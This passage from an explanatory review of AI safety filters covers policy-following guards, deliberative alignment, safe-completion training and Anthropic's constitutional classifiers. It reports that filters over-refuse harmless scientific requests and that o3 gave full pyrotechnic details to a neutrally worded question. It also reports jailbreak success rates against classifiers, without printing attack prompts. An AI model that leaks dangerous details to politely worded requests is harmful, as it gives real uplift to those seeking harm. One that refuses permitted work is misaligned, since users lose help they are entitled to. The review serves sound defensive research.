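For example, a question about how to commit murder may show harmful intention but demonstrate nothing. A model that follows the criteria should label it unsafe on intention and safe on demonstration.

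GPT-4.1 scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. For example, a text counted as unsafe on intention if it scored above 3 for both harmful subject matter and approval of harm, and its approval score exceeded its neutrality score by more than 2. Five people also annotated 200 texts, and their majority view matched the labels on 82% of the texts for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration.

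The table's middle columns cover online comments, and the last column covers messages to chatbots for which intention and demonstration called for different labels.

| Model | Offensive wording caught | Harmful intention caught | Both labels right when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 25% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 33% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 52% | 15% |

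Tossing a coin for each label would get both right 25% of the time, so the models must often have given the same label on both criteria. They also flagged many mild, joking or quoted words as offensive. Gemini and GPT-5.2 missed most of the comments with harmful intention, an error that lets civil hate through.

The models were better at separating appearance from intention. When a comment's correct labels differed on those two criteria, Gemini and GPT-5.2 got both right more than 70% of the time. Most of these comments were probably rude but harmless. If so, the result shows that the models can recognize when harsh words are harmless, but not that they can find harm in civil ones. The labels for both criteria are also disputable, because pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time on appearance and 71% on intention, compared with 83% on demonstration.

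Developers can train a model to follow rules by showing it the same content under different sets of rules. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained this way. The correct label is recalculated for each set of rules, so the guard cannot succeed by memorising which topics are dangerous. *LPG* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether a guard changes its verdict when a new rule makes a text acceptable. According to *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), existing image filters often recognise risky content but do not reliably follow changed rules.

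Some guards now handle long lists of rules well. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard for rules that users write themselves, and reports that the guard named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of examples. But a guard that adapts well to new rules could still miss harmful intent when it is worded politely.

### Teaching a chatbot the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that trains the chatbot itself to apply safety rules. The model first answers requests with the relevant rules in its instructions. OpenAI then removes the rules and trains the model on the requests, its reasoning and its answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, a judge model that is given the rules rewards good answers. OpenAI reports that its o1 model became better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The harmless requests came from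 XSTest, which is now too easy to show differences between the newest models.

A model can learn to reason about safety and still give unsafe answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the reasoning of larger ones. They then sampled eight answers to each harmful request, and found that many requests that had received an unsafe answer on a single attempt received mostly safe answers across the eight. The unsafe answers were internally closer to the model's state before the safety training.

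Choosing the answer furthest from that earlier state cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the set of requests. It also lowered scores in mathematics by about 8% and in general knowledge by about 11%. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training examples and judged the results, the kind of circular use that Hartmann and colleagues criticise in research with Perspective.

### Checking the answer

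A civil request for dangerous help does no damage unless the chatbot gives a dangerous answer. A filter can therefore judge the answer and rely less on the request's wording.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusal training depends too much on guessing the user's intent. In an example from the paper, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked a neutrally worded question about pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

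OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, safe completion, which rewards the model according to its answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and helpfulness includes offering safer alternatives. In a hypothetical example, a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation without usable details scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

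Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe completion in two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious. Human reviewers compared answers to a smaller set of prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

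GPT-5 also gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for prompts with unclear intent and 10 for malicious ones, although the two models differ in more than their safety training. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of them a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers.

Wording still has some influence under this method. Under OpenAI's policy, the chatbot should disengage when a user states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Yuan and colleagues did not systematically compare blunt and civil versions of the same requests, so the size of any remaining gap between them is unknown. Failures also remain common on difficult tests. In those reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, an October version of GPT-5 gave safe answers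 85% of the time for non-violent hate and 71% for threatening harassment.

### Separate classifiers for answers

Anthropic checks answers with separate classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content. The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

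*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and required 23.7% more computation. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

That version judged requests and answers separately, but some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together while the chatbot is still writing. To reduce computation, a lightweight probe first screens every exchange using the chatbot's activations. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores to decide whether to block the answer.

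The table compares four versions. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
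| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but the ranking by serious failures is uncertain. The final system had one such failure in about 198,000 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate extends to about 28 per million, which is higher than any rate in the table. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as 87% lower than the original 0.38%, but it is only about a third lower than the rebuilt first version's rate.

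A low overall refusal rate can hide frequent refusals of people who work on sensitive subjects. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In Jordan's tests, an Anthropic input filter caused most of Claude Opus 5's refusals on the difficult part of OR-Bench.

The probe and the classifier made fairly different errors, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Karne found almost no benefit from combining monitors, but those monitors processed only requests, whereas Anthropic's also process the answer. This may explain the different results, though the two studies also used different models and kinds of attack.

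### Using the conversation and the account

Context matters most when the same words can have two meanings. "Soy" is usually a food, but Kruk and colleagues note that it can also be a coded way to call someone liberal and therefore weak. The surrounding conversation often shows which meaning the writer intends. Yet most research on hate-speech detection has tested posts in isolation, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025).

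In chatbot conversations, context can reveal a danger that no single message shows. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps these summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks.

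In OpenAI's tests, this training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so these percentages do not show how many failures remain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in one could make a later, innocent request look dangerous. The system does not yet cover biological or cybersecurity risks.

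Researchers have also tried using information about the account to detect hateful posts. In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) added data on who followed whom among 1,836 Twitter users. They reasoned that people tend to connect with others like themselves, so a writer's connections may help to classify a post. Adding the data significantly improved the classification of about 16,000 tweets as racist, sexist or neither.

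But all 1,939 racist tweets came from five accounts, and tweets from the same accounts appeared in both the training and test data. The classifier could therefore do well by recognising those accounts, without getting any better at interpreting what people wrote. About 400 users had no connections in the data, so the method added nothing for them.

### Privacy and guilt by association

Even a filter given only text can learn who wrote it. In *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) trained a hate-speech detector on tweets from the same collection and used a probe to guess the author from the detector's internal states. Among ten authors, the probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common one. It was right 84% of the time on the same language model without hate-speech training, so most of the clues were in the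 writing itself. On Reddit comments, training the detector did not make authors easier to identify.

The detector's false-alarm rate also varied between the ten authors, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Some had only a handful of tweets in the test, so chance could explain much of this variation. Meisenbacher and colleagues warn that such detectors could be used to profile people. They found it difficult but possible to remove signs of authorship while keeping signs of hate.

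Using account data on purpose raises stronger objections. To recognise reclaimed slurs as Chance and Chang's annotators did, a platform would have to know or guess whether a writer is black, gay or a woman. Platforms that collected this information to protect minorities would also create a record that others could misuse.

Judging people by their connections can also punish the innocent. Suppose 60% of the posts that use a certain term in one online community use it in its coded, hateful sense. A filter that blocked the term for everyone in that community would also remove the other 40%, including some posts by critics or journalists who follow the group to report on it. Treating membership as one clue among several would reduce these errors, but members would still face a stricter standard than everyone else.

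More context does not always reveal intent either. People repeat phrases without knowing their coded meaning, and a history of hateful posts does not prove that the next one is hateful.

### One civil sentence under each approach

Mendelsohn and colleagues illustrate a dog whistle with the mild sentence "We need to end the cosmopolitan experiment." Suppose someone posts it on a website and also asks a chatbot to expand it into a speech. The table gives the likely result of each approach, inferred from the evidence above rather than tested directly.

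| Approach | The post | The request for a speech |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule against coded antisemitism could apply, but the sentence alone does not settle its meaning | The same problem arises |
| Answer | There is no answer to check | The filter could block a speech about Jewish influence and allow one about global trade |
| Context | Earlier posts about Jewish conspiracies would support the coded meaning, and posts about trade the ordinary one | Earlier messages could help in the same way |

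Answer checking suits requests for dangerous help, because the answer has to contain the dangerous information however politely the user asks. It cannot catch hateful posts, romance scams or manipulation between partners, where no chatbot writes the harmful words. If it judges each reply alone, it can also miss a chatbot that manipulates a user gradually.

Judging text against a written policy can catch hate stated openly in civil language, such as the demand to take the vote away from people on welfare. This works only if the policy covers the denial of rights, and platform rules often leave out discrimination. A policy also cannot supply facts missing from the text, such as whether Anna really was lonely when she last lived away from home.

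Context helps most with dog whistles and with manipulation that builds up over many messages. It helps little when a harmful request is the first message from a new account, or when people don't reveal their aims.
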